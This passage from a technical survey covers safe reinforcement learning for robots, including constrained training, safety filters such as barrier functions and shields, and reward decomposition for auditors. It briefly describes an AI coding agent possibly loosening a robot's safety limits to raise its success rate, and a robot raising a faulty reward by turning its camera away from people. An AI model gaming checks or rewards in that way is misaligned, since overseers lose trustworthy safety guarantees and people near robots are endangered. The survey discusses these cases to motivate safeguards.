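| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The policy with all the limits never broke a hard one. It broke the soft limit on speed fairly often because the farthest targets were 2.5 m away, and reaching them in ten seconds required moving at 0.25 m/s for the entire run. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues consider this an acceptable compromise and describe soft limits as strong preferences. A limit on speed near people would probably need to be hard, even if the robot then missed some targets.

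### Comparisons with weighted rewards

The lunar experiment compares training with and without soft limits, so it doesn't show whether penalties could have worked as well. The household-robot experiment in *SafeVLA* is a more direct test, because Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with a penalty and another with a constraint. The constrained policy had fewer than half as many violations as the penalized one.

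That difference is weaker evidence about the methods than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues chose the limit. They set the budget at 20% of the task-only robot's cost, or about 8.7 violations per run, and the constrained policy ended up close to that, with 8.1. The success rates are more informative. The constrained policy completed the task more often than the penalized one, so its lower violation count didn't come from abandoning the task. A different penalty weight might have narrowed the gap, but the designer would have had to search for that weight.

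Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward entirely. Their robot has six telescopic legs, most of them with driving wheels, and had to stand up from a random pose. They stated the task as a set of limits, such as ending with every hip joint within 0.001 radians of its target, and let multipliers set the weights. They compared this method with five ordinary rewards, each with a term for pose and a penalty for falling. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the constrained version only the limits on final pose and falling.

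In tests from ten starting poses, the constrained policy stood up, but none of the policies trained on the hand-written rewards reached the upright pose. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work. The five rewards differed mainly in how they scored the pose, and a longer search might have found a good one. The result is therefore evidence that constraints can be easier to design than rewards, and weaker evidence that no reward could produce the behaviour.

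They added further limits one at a time. A limit of 2 radians per second on how fast the legs could swing reduced the top speed from 8.9 to 1.1. A limit on the body's final tilt reduced it from about 4 degrees to less than 0.1. With all the limits, the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero, and the pose score was slightly lower than with the first two limits alone.

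The weight on falling settled early in training, once the robot had learned not to fall. The weight on tilt rose and then fell. The weights on pose, floor contact and leg swing kept rising, which suggests that those limits were hard for the policy to meet. If a weight never settles, its limit may be too strict for the task or may conflict with another limit.

Kim and colleagues' results also mainly concern design effort. Engineers often combine ten or more reward terms to make a legged robot walk naturally, and they may tune the weights for months. Kim and colleagues used three reward terms and moved the other requirements into constraints, including limits on joint torque, body contact and foot slipping. They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, adjusting only one reward weight between robots. They report that the robots walked about as well as robots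 using the best existing controllers. Some of their constraints, such as one requiring a trotting rhythm, concern style of movement rather than safety.

Jiang and colleagues compared different ways of training under a constraint, but did not include a version that relied on weighted rewards alone. Their simulated car had to swerve round an obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. One version based the cost on the car's current danger. The others based it on an estimate of the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. The software had learned this estimate from over 300 test drives by professional drivers.

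| Cost based on | Weight update | Avoided collision | Reached target | Average steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable-failure set | PID | 100% | 100% | 0.093 rad |
| Current danger | PID | 100% | 70% | 0.103 rad |
| Unavoidable-failure set | Ordinary | 100% | 90% | 0.115 rad |

The forward-looking cost seems to have helped the car recover after the swerve. The benefit of the PID controller is less certain, because the averages cover only ten random seeds and a single failure could explain the difference between 90% and 100%. Every version also had a fixed collision penalty in its reward, so the prevention of collisions can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

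### Choosing the limit

One objection to constraints is that somebody still has to choose the limits. This can be easy for hardware limits because, as Kim and colleagues point out, software can read the permitted joint angles, speeds and torques from the file that describes the robot. But no such file specifies how far the robot should stay from a patient. The limit of 25 in several of these experiments is only a benchmark convention.

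A limit in physical units is easier to discuss than a weight. A nurse can say whether half a metre is too close, but has no way to judge a penalty weight of 0.3. Designers can also measure how much a limit reduces performance before choosing it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a simulated car with separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three budgets at zero, the average return was −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the return to 2.4. Raising only the budget for touching vases increased it to 2.2, and raising only the budget for moving them increased it to 6.6, so the ban on moving vases restricted the task most. A designer would still have to decide how much damage to vases is acceptable.

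Constrained training can also be unstable or produce timid robots, as the multiplier example showed. One remedy is to enforce limits gradually. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raised the maximum termination probability for soft limits from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, so the robot could learn the task before the limits became strict. Sometimes the choice of algorithm matters more. A common multiplier method and the constraints-as-terminations method both failed to learn the standing-up task, while two other multiplier methods succeeded with the same constraints.

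### Outside the training conditions

A policy that meets every limit in training may still break them elsewhere. On simulated hills, the lunar robot exceeded its speed limit 11.7% of the time on the easiest slopes and 15.1% on the hardest. It had no hard violations in 5,000 runs, which is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of about one run in 1,700.

Some of these policies have also worked on real machines. Ishihara and colleagues' robot stood up from all 19 poses they tried, including nine harder than those in the simulated tests. Jiang and colleagues' policy steered a real car around an obstacle at about 15 m/s, with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner. But the obstacle was stationary, as it had been in training, and neither experiment tested how the machine would respond to people walking nearby.

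The fetch robot's policy learns what is safe from the people it meets in training. If those people all walk at 1.6 m/s or less, the robot may meet its limit and still start braking too late for a running child. The multiplier can't correct this, since it stops changing when training ends. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues suggest combining their policy with a certified safety filter, which would check the robot's actions while it works.

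## Correcting unsafe actions while the robot runs

A safety filter checks each action that a learned policy proposes. If the action respects the safety limit, the robot carries it out. If not, the filter alters it as little as possible or replaces it with a fallback, such as braking. The robot can stay safe even if the policy is unsafe, provided the filter's information about people is accurate, the robot moves as predicted, and some safe action exists.

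### Learned goals with a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed an early version for self-driving cars in 2016. They argued that penalties large enough to rule out rare accidents make the return too noisy to learn from, so they split the policy in two. The learned part chooses "desires": a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to, go ahead of, or keep clear of each nearby vehicle.

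A conventional planner with no learned parts turns the desires into a path for the next second. It scores each path by how far the path departs from the desires. For example, a path scores worse if the car reaches a crossing point less than half a second after a vehicle it should give way to. The planner then picks the best path among those that stay on the road and away from where other vehicles will be at about the same time. If the learned part outputs a desire to go first through a gap that is too small, the car waits.

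The planner has to predict where the other vehicles will be, so the limits are only as reliable as the predictions. The team demonstrated the system on a double merge, in which cars arriving from two sides have to cross over. They used proprietary software and describe the test as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. Their paper is therefore more useful for its argument than as evidence that the split prevents crashes.

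Later systems use similar splits. Thumm and colleagues, for example, separate users' preferences from safety control. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let AI coding agents rewrite the software that trains real robot arms. The agents can't change the limits on the arms' positions and movements during this work. Otherwise, an agent might loosen them to raise the success rate. Violating a limit ends the attempt and resets the scene.

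### From a distance limit to a speed limit

A control barrier function turns a limit on distance into a limit on speed. Let *d* be the clearance, *d*_min the smallest clearance allowed and *h* = *d* − *d*_min the remaining margin. The margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to its size:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Since *d*_min is fixed, the margin shrinks exactly as fast as the gap closes. If *v* is the closing speed, then *dh*/*dt* = −*v*, and the condition becomes

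$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{min})$$

With a clearance of 1.5 m, a limit of 0.5 m and α = 1 per second, the closing speed may be at most 1.0 m/s. If the fetch robot's policy proposes 0.7 m/s towards a person standing still, the filter does not change it. If the policy proposes 1.4 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. The maximum falls to 0.5 m/s at a clearance of 1.0 m, and to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. If the robot always approaches at the maximum speed, its margin above the 0.5 m limit falls from 1 m to 0.37 m after one second and 0.05 m after three, but never reaches zero.

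A larger α lets the robot approach faster and brake later. With α = 10, it could keep moving at 1.0 m/s until the margin was only 0.1 m. The robot from the separation example needs 0.15 m to stop once its brakes engage, so it would break the limit. The designer has to choose a barrier that the robot can brake hard enough to satisfy.

If the person is moving too, the closing speed is the robot's approach speed *u* plus the person's speed *w*, so

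$$u \le \alpha\,(d - d_{min}) - w$$

For a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 1.5 m away, this gives *u* ≤ 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the robot must retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster. If a wall blocks its retreat, no allowed action exists, because even standing still leaves a closing speed of 1.6 m/s.

If the person keeps approaching, an open room only postpones the problem. As the margin shrinks, the required retreat speed rises towards 1.6 m/s. A robot with a top speed of 1.0 m/s has no allowed action once the gap is below 1.1 m. The barrier condition doesn't specify what to do then, so the designer has to add a fallback.

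A real arm needs such a condition for many points on its surface. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the arm and anything it is holding with sample points, then finds the joint speeds closest to the policy's plan that satisfy every condition at once. In a test with 679 points, updating the safety map and solving for the joint speeds took 8.5 milliseconds on average. On the real arm, the policy produces a new plan ten times a second, while the filter runs 150 times a second, so it can respond to a hand that appears between plans.

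### Other ways to check an action

Barrier functions are one of several designs, which differ mainly in what the designer has to know beforehand.

| Design | What it does | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Limits how fast the margin can shrink | A formula for the margin and a model of how actions change it |
| Reachability | Keeps the robot out of the unavoidable-failure set, or checks that it can still stop safely | The failure set, the robot's dynamics, and bounds on how people move |
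| Shield over discrete actions | Removes actions that are too likely to lead to harm from a short list | The probability of each next state after each action |
| Restricted directions | Converts every choice the policy makes into a movement that respects the limit | A smooth formula for the limit, the robot's equations of motion, and a way to get obstacles' speeds |

Engineers can do the heavy calculation for a reachability filter before the robot starts work. Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, calculate in advance whether a policy will reach a goal without entering the failure set. The state of their robot arm is described by 20 numbers, so they use a neural network to approximate the answer, and the approximation may contain errors. They also filter the person's request instead of the robot's action. If the robot would probably drop the red bowl,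 it offers to fetch the brown one.

Predictive filters simulate the robot's next few steps and check that it can still reach a safe state. They tend to need less preparation than other filters but more computing while the robot runs, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024).

Liu and colleagues, who built the robot that delivered a cup to a distracted person, restrict how the robot can move near a limit. Far from any limit, the policy has its full range of movements. Near one, the software shrinks the range in the dangerous direction, so the same policy output moves the robot toward the limit more slowly. The software makes this adjustment during both training and deployment.

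### A penalty compared with a shield

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) compares a penalty with a filter for a simulated car trained to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The car could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. For every state and action, the researchers calculated the probability of completing the turn without a collision if the car acted as safely as possible afterwards. The filter allowed only actions for which this probability exceeded 99.99%.

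They tested each policy in 10,000 simulated runs.

| Traffic | Penalty: collisions | Penalty: time steps | Shield: collisions | Shield: time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63% | 22.7 | 0% | 17.2 |
| One car | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0% | 22.4 |
| Both | 0.96% | 22.2 | 0% | 28.5 |

The shielded car took 28% longer in mixed traffic, but with only a pedestrian it was both faster and safer. Although it took 87 steps in mixed traffic, a car that chose at random among the actions the shield allowed also had no collisions, so the safety came from the shield rather than the learning.

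Bouton and colleagues tried collision penalties between 1 and 5, with a reward of 1 for completing the turn. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that still completed the turn in a reasonable time. With a penalty of 5, the car never left its starting position. At that penalty, ignoring discounting and the small penalty for each step, attempting the turn has a positive expected return only if fewer than one attempt in six ends in a collision, and an untrained car may collide more often than that.

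The result depends on knowing how the traffic behaves. The simulated pedestrian walked at 1 m/s with random variation, and the other car followed a few simple rules. Bouton and colleagues say the model used to calculate the shield must be conservative for the result to hold in the real world. They also note that more simulations could produce collisions, because the specification permits a small risk.

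### Filters on robot arms

Liu and colleagues ran 25 trials in which their real robot delivered a cup beside a person who had been told to ignore it. The cup held granulated sugar instead of water so that spills did no damage. The robot had no collisions and succeeded in 96% of trials. Its closest approach averaged 18.5 cm, which a fixed half-metre limit would have forbidden. The trials are encouraging, but 25 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 11%. In simulation, the robot had about nine collisions in two million training steps, even with the restriction in place.

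*Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* uses a neural network as the safety check, estimating the risk of a future collision on a scale from 0 to 1. A precise conventional controller normally moves the arm, but when the risk rises above 0.8, a learned avoidance policy takes over until the risk falls.

In 50 simulated trials at each speed, the arm never hit a stationary obstacle, but it hit one moving at 0.2 m/s in 6% of trials and one moving at 0.4 m/s in 36%. People walk about four times as fast as 0.4 m/s. Better perception would help only partly, since a conventional method given the obstacle's exact position and shape still collided in 18% of trials at 0.4 m/s.

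Several recent filters protect vision-language-action models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive, so they are convenient to add to a large policy without retraining it. Wilkinson and colleagues compared their filter with no filter and with the one from *VLSA* by Hu and colleagues, which protects only the end of the arm. They ran 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks among obstacles for each method.

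| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| *VLSA* | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Both filters made the robot safer and more successful. Protecting the whole arm and the held object prevented about two thirds of the collisions that remained under *VLSA*. But it did not increase the share of tasks completed without a collision, because the robot also failed more often. Some failures occurred when the policy kept directing the robot to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

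Moving obstacles are harder to avoid than stationary ones. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) tested a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm and follows one named hazard with a camera. In simulation, the share of attempts that disturbed the hazard by more than a millimetre fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 without.

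### Swerving or slowing down

A filter can make a policy fail by moving the robot into situations the policy wasn't trained on. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) studies policies that imitate human demonstrations. A barrier filter pushes the arm sideways around a moving object, into positions that the demonstrations don't contain, where the policy's next action may make little sense. The paper's own filter only slows or stops the arm along its intended path. The policy receives camera images and joint positions but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs.

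On three simulated tasks with a ball moving over the table, the policy succeeded in 91% of attempts on average without a filter. It succeeded in 4% with the barrier filter and in 69% or 72% with the braking filter, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wilkinson and colleagues, whose barrier filter improved success. One likely reason is that Wilkinson's team treats several of the policy's actions as a single path and steers the arm back to it after a detour. The tasks and obstacles also differed, so the 4% isn't necessarily typical of barrier filters.

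The two designs also provide different guarantees. A barrier condition that includes the person's speed can require the robot to retreat. A braking filter ensures only that the robot has stopped, or is moving gently enough, when contact occurs. This guarantee is weaker, but the robot can still meet it when a wall behind it prevents retreat.

### Learning behind a filter

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing the same forbidden action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the resulting chattering, in which the policy pushes towards the limit, the filter stops it, and the robot jerks back and forth. On a small real drone, a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed its route poorly once the filter was on.

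Training behind a filter can also leave the policy unsafe without it. Suppose that the fetch robot's policy proposes moving towards a person at 1.4 m/s and the filter reduces this to 1.0 m/s. Many training algorithms must record the proposed action along with what happened after the correction. In this record, proposing 1.4 m/s led to a prompt delivery and no collision. The collision that the filter prevented is missing from the training data, so training gives the policy no incentive to propose a slower speed. If somebody then switches the filter off, the robot approaches at 1.4 m/s.

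Bouton and colleagues' shielded car also never receives the collision penalty, and its estimates of future reward are inaccurate in the dangerous states it never visits. The design therefore uses the safest available action in those states instead of the learned policy.

One remedy is to penalize corrections. If *a* is the proposed action and *a*_safe the corrected one, the reward becomes

$$r - w\,\lVert a - a_{safe} \rVert^2$$

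In the example, the robot loses 0.16*w* for proposing 1.4 m/s, and the penalty grows disproportionately with larger corrections. This penalty arrives before any harm occurs, unlike a penalty for collisions. The designer again has to choose a weight, but a poor choice is less dangerous while the filter is on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that the penalty doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will always propose safe actions, so the filter is still needed.

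Some researchers see no need for the policy to be safe on its own if the filter will always be on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can still reach the best performance possible within the safety limits. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward, and the policy learns from how the filter changes the outcome. For example, if the filter makes a crowded route slow, the policy can learn to take another route.

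A policy trained with a safety filter learns to act with that filter in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. If a hospital later increased the fetch robot's required clearance from half a metre to one metre, the policy would be running under a limit it hadn't trained with. The robot might be safer but get stuck in corridors it used to manage.

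A filter that learns from experience has fewer dangerous situations to learn from as the task policy improves. *FAITH* therefore keeps old records of unsafe and borderline moments and continues to train the filter on them.

### When the assumptions fail

The filter can't respond to an obstacle that no sensor detects, which Wilkinson and colleagues give as one reason why collisions remained even in simulation. An estimate of an obstacle's position can also go out of date. When Agarwal and Raghunathan moved the hazard 25 mm from where the filter had last located it, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, but at 50 mm it kept only 28%. In another test, the software misidentified the hazard in 6 of 624 attempts and guarded the wrong object.

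The software must also distinguish the robot from its surroundings. If the map includes the arm as an obstacle, the robot tries to avoid itself. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore discard sensor readings very close to the arm, assuming nothing else is there. In tests of the tool-aware system, one comparison method that removed the robot from its map sometimes removed nearby obstacles too, which led to unexpected collisions.

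A correct command doesn't help if the robot carries it out badly. Wilkinson and colleagues calculate safe joint speeds, so their guarantee requires the motors to follow those speeds closely. It also requires a held object to stay in place in the gripper, because an object that slips can hit something even if every command was safe. Liu and colleagues' method also needs accurate motor control, as well as near-perfect perception, which they got from a motion-capture system that most buildings don't have.

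A filter can underestimate or overestimate how people will move. A filter with α = 1 that treats everyone as stationary lets the fetch robot approach a person 1.5 m away at up to 1.0 m/s. If that person is walking at the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap can close at 2.6 m/s. The filter slows the robot as the gap shrinks, but the robot can still break the half-metre limit in just under half a second. A filter that assumes everyone might walk at the robot at 1.6 m/s avoids this, but the robot must then back away from anyone closer than 2.1 m.

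Measuring each person's speed is a compromise, but people can change direction between measurements. Römer and colleagues instead assume maximum speeds and accelerations for people, and allow for sensor delay and measurement error. Their guarantee holds for any movement within those bounds, though a running child may exceed them.

Finally, there may be no safe action left, as with the robot against the wall. Römer and colleagues' robot follows the last stopping movement that passed the check. Bouton and colleagues' car takes the action with the best chance of avoiding a collision, and *Turning Safety into Competence* uses a learned fallback policy. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter carries out the policy's original action and logs the event, so it provides no protection when the danger may be greatest. They acknowledge this and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result instead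 of a guarantee.

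## Keeping objective terms separate and reading them

An outsider has to judge a robot's safety from the numbers the developer provides, no matter how the designer built it in. Suppose an auditor compares two policies for the fetch robot, using figures averaged over many runs.

| Policy | Progress | Energy | Clearance | Scalar return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 120 | −10 | −30 | 80 |

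The totals are equal, as they were for the two robots compared earlier, but the other columns show that policy B loses 30 points by crowding people and makes them up with faster progress. The auditor can also use these columns to rescore the policies under different rules. If the clearance penalty were doubled, policy A would still have 80 points and policy B would have 50. If the rules instead allowed a clearance penalty of at most 10 points, policy A would pass and policy B would fail.

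Even the full table is hard to interpret, because the meaning of 30 points depends on the weight of the penalty. If the designer subtracts 0.3 points for each step within half a metre of a person, policy B is too close for 100 steps, or ten seconds, in an average run. At 10 points per step, it is too close for only 0.3 seconds. The auditor therefore needs the weight or the raw step count as well as the points.

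### Predicting each term separately

The table describes what the robot did. To explain why it chose one action over another, researchers look at its predictions. Many training algorithms estimate, for each available action, the return the robot can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. This estimate is the Q-value. In reward decomposition, the software learns a separate Q-value for each term *c*, and these add up to the total:

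$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed using the separate values to explain decisions. For example, these values could help explain why the fetch robot drives straight past somebody or takes a detour.

| Term | Straight on | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
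| Energy | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Clearance | −2.0 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Smoothness | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | 5.2 | 5.8 | +0.6 |

The robot takes the detour, and the last column shows what it gains and loses. With many terms such a list gets long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also shorten it to a minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The detour's disadvantages add up to 1.3, and the gain in clearance is larger, so clearance alone is a sufficient explanation.

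The values add up correctly only if they all describe the same future behaviour. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, ensured this with the following update after each step:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big(R_c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\big)$$

Here *α* is the learning rate, *s′* is the next situation and *a′* is the action that the policy as a whole takes there. Since *a′* is the same for every term, the updates add up to the ordinary update for the total.

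If the software instead optimized each term separately, it would choose the next action that was best for that term alone. Suppose the robot can enter a doorway and then either deliver a cup through a crowd, for 10 points of progress and −8 of clearance, or return to its dock, for 0 of each. Entering has a separate progress value of 10, because delivering is best for progress, and a separate clearance value of 0, because returning is best for clearance. These values sum to 10, but the robot can't both deliver the cup and return to its dock, so the highest total it can get is 2. If another route had a total of 5, the robot would wrongly prefer the doorway.

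With exact calculations, this error can only make an action look too good, because each term's value assumes that later actions will be the best ones for that term alone. Russell and Zimdars (2003) reported in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that basing every term's values on the action actually taken leads to the best overall policy, while optimizing them separately leads to worse behaviour.

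Even when all the values describe one policy, that policy may not be the one the robot uses after training. Anderson and colleagues trained an agent on a simple war game in which it lost points for damaging its own side. During training it acted randomly, at first 90% of the time and later 10%, and some of these random actions hit friendly units. The random actions stopped after training, but the agent still predicted heavy losses from friendly damage, even for many attacks on enemies. A fetch robot trained this way might predict collisions that the finished policy would never cause. An auditor can catch such errors by comparing the predictions with recorded runs.

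One number per term also leaves out timing. A clearance value of −2 could mean that the robot expects to crowd someone immediately or half a minute later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) splits the prediction by time step, both for the action the robot chose and for those it rejected.

Both kinds of breakdown are possible without retraining the robot. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of an existing reward so that it returns each part separately, and other copies of the model check and debug the result. A simulator then runs the policy forward from a given action and records each part at each step. The system was built around a controller for water tanks, but the approach could work for a robot if the auditor had a good simulator and the reward's code. It wouldn't help with a reward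 fitted to human comparisons, because a neural network's code has no separate lines for clearance and progress.

### What people understood from the terms

Anderson and colleagues tested whether separate terms help people understand an agent. They recruited 124 university students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. At 14 decision points in the war game, the students predicted what the agent would attack and then saw its choice. Three groups also saw an explanation, and a control group did not. The first group saw bars for six kinds of predicted reward, the second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a prediction, and the third saw both.

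At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, students who had seen bars also scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). But students with bars found the task more mentally demanding than those with only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

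Better descriptions didn't always mean better predictions. At three of the 14 decision points, the students with both explanations predicted the agent's choice least accurately and the control group predicted it most accurately. The bars did seem to help students predict one odd habit, the agent's tendency to ignore enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack. In one such case, only 19 students predicted the choice correctly, and 68% of them had seen bars. All eight students who noticed the agent's excessive caution about friendly damage had also seen bars.

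In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities and asked people which of two terms each agent valued more, a question closer to an auditor's. The analysis included 127 online participants for a simulated motorway and 159 for Pacman. Some saw short videos of the agent, and others saw still images with a bar for each term. The bars improved people's judgements in both settings, even though the people who saw them had less footage.

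The task suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Pacman, they had worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also displayed. The bars may also have been inexact. The paper describes updating each term's value individually, and if each update used the best next action for its own term, the values would have the doorway problem.

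The Pacman agents also show why reward weights are a poor guide to an agent's priorities. An ordinary pill was worth 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but an agent trained with equal weights on all the terms concentrated on pills because there were so many of them. The companion robot's tracking reward could likewise outweigh its larger obstacle penalty by occurring more often.

People may understand more if they can also see what the agent gave up. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made videos that showed what a simulated car did beside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for a few steps. In one study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In another, 49 people saw all three types except the plain summary. The table shows how often participants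 correctly judged which of two terms a car valued more.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain video summary | 31% | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Term bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination helped considerably, though people still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong. In the second study they always saw it last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result. The people who did best with the combination didn't necessarily like it. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked it last, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether an explanation works.

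The choice of scenes also affected the results. In a further test, Amitai and colleagues showed situations chosen by how often they occurred. When these were uninformative, participants who saw only the bars or only the videos did worse than chance. If a developer chooses which of the fetch robot's decisions to explain, an auditor could easily get twenty charts that are clear but uninformative because they only cover empty corridors.

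A robot's reward may have far more terms than these agents had, and adding detail makes explanations harder to use. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) reports an experiment with 51 people in which each square of a small grid had a reward. Participants saw maps that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They understood the reward less well when merging distorted its values, but more complex maps also took more mental work in the combined results for two grids. A second experiment, which used colours, also linked distortion to poorer understanding when people ranked the values, but its evidence about workload was weaker when each reward was considered separately.

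A developer with twenty terms might combine contact, clearance and speed near people into one term called "safety" to make the chart easier to read. The auditor could then no longer distinguish a robot that often came slightly too close to people from one that occasionally hit somebody.

Nearly all of these participants were lay people who spent minutes or a couple of hours on games and simulated driving. A safety auditor would have more training and time, but would also face a more complicated machine and a developer with an interest in the outcome, so it is unclear how far the results apply to auditors. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes using separate value estimates to help designers work out why training has gone wrong. But finding a fault in one's own design is easier than assessing someone else's, because the designer knows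 what each term was meant to do.

### Examining a reward learned as one number

When designers use comparisons to train a single reward covering safety, speed and smoothness, they have no separate terms to publish. An auditor can still examine the learned reward. This has an advantage over watching the finished robot, because bad behaviour could come from either a faulty reward or a failure to train the policy properly.

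In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps to guess what a reward model had learned, then tested the guesses with specially made inputs. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners, and the agent covered the block when it arrived. The researchers fitted a neural network directly to the true rewards, which should have been easier than learning from people's comparisons.

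The saliency maps suggested that the network had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal block was visible. When the researchers removed the block, the network gave almost 1 point. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of them, it gave almost 0. A robot's reward model could make a similar mistake by giving high scores when no person is visible nearby. The robot could then raise its reward by turning its camera away from people.

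The same method revealed a shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the reward model relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. When the researchers removed the score, the predicted rewards became much noisier. A policy trained on them still averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. In the grid world with two goals, a policy trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

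Saliency maps and test inputs can therefore show which information a reward model uses, but not how much a fault will affect the trained policy. If the grid had contained an object that deleted the goal blocks, the faulty reward would have led the agent to seek it out. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods could create a false sense of security, since a reward model may have faults that none of the tests reveal.

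Part of the difficulty is that very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, take advantage of this by looking for a simpler reward that is equivalent to the learned one. They use potential shaping, which gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* as follows:

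$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. The potentials cancel except for the starting state's, which the policy can't affect, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In runs of limited length, this requires the final state to have a potential of zero. Software can search for the potentials that make most rewards close to zero, or that make rewards change as smoothly as possible, and display the resulting rewards.

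This worked well on rewards that the researchers had deliberately complicated. On a ten-by-ten grid, it reduced a confusing pattern of numbers to something close to the original single reward at the goal. It worked less well on rewards learned from simulated comparisons. For a car that had to climb a hill, the simplified reward was noisy but much easier to follow. On the grid, the goal became somewhat more visible, but the reward was still hard to read.

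The remaining noise is informative because it probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. The method can remove harmless complications, but it can't label what is left or separate clearance from speed. Two rewards that rank policies identically may also differ in how easy they are to train on, so the robot could behave differently even though the best policy is the same.

A more ambitious method comes from language models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, rebuild a reward by comparing a model's answers before and after training on human feedback. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one. They fit a reward *R* that makes it as easy as possible to pick out the trained model's answer:

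$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained model}) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with five options instead of two. If training made one answer eight times as likely and didn't change the probability of another, the first answer's reconstructed reward should be about 2.1 points higher than the second's, since ln 8 ≈ 2.1.

The next step splits the reward into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes complicated internal activity with a few active features at a time, produces a list of features for each answer. Each feature has a fixed weight, so the reward is approximately

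$$\hat R = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + \text{constant}$$

where *f_i* is the strength of feature *i* and *ω_i* is its weight. Another language model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and suggests a label. When the researchers examined a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, which fell into groups such as restating a point, adding caveats and padding with lists.

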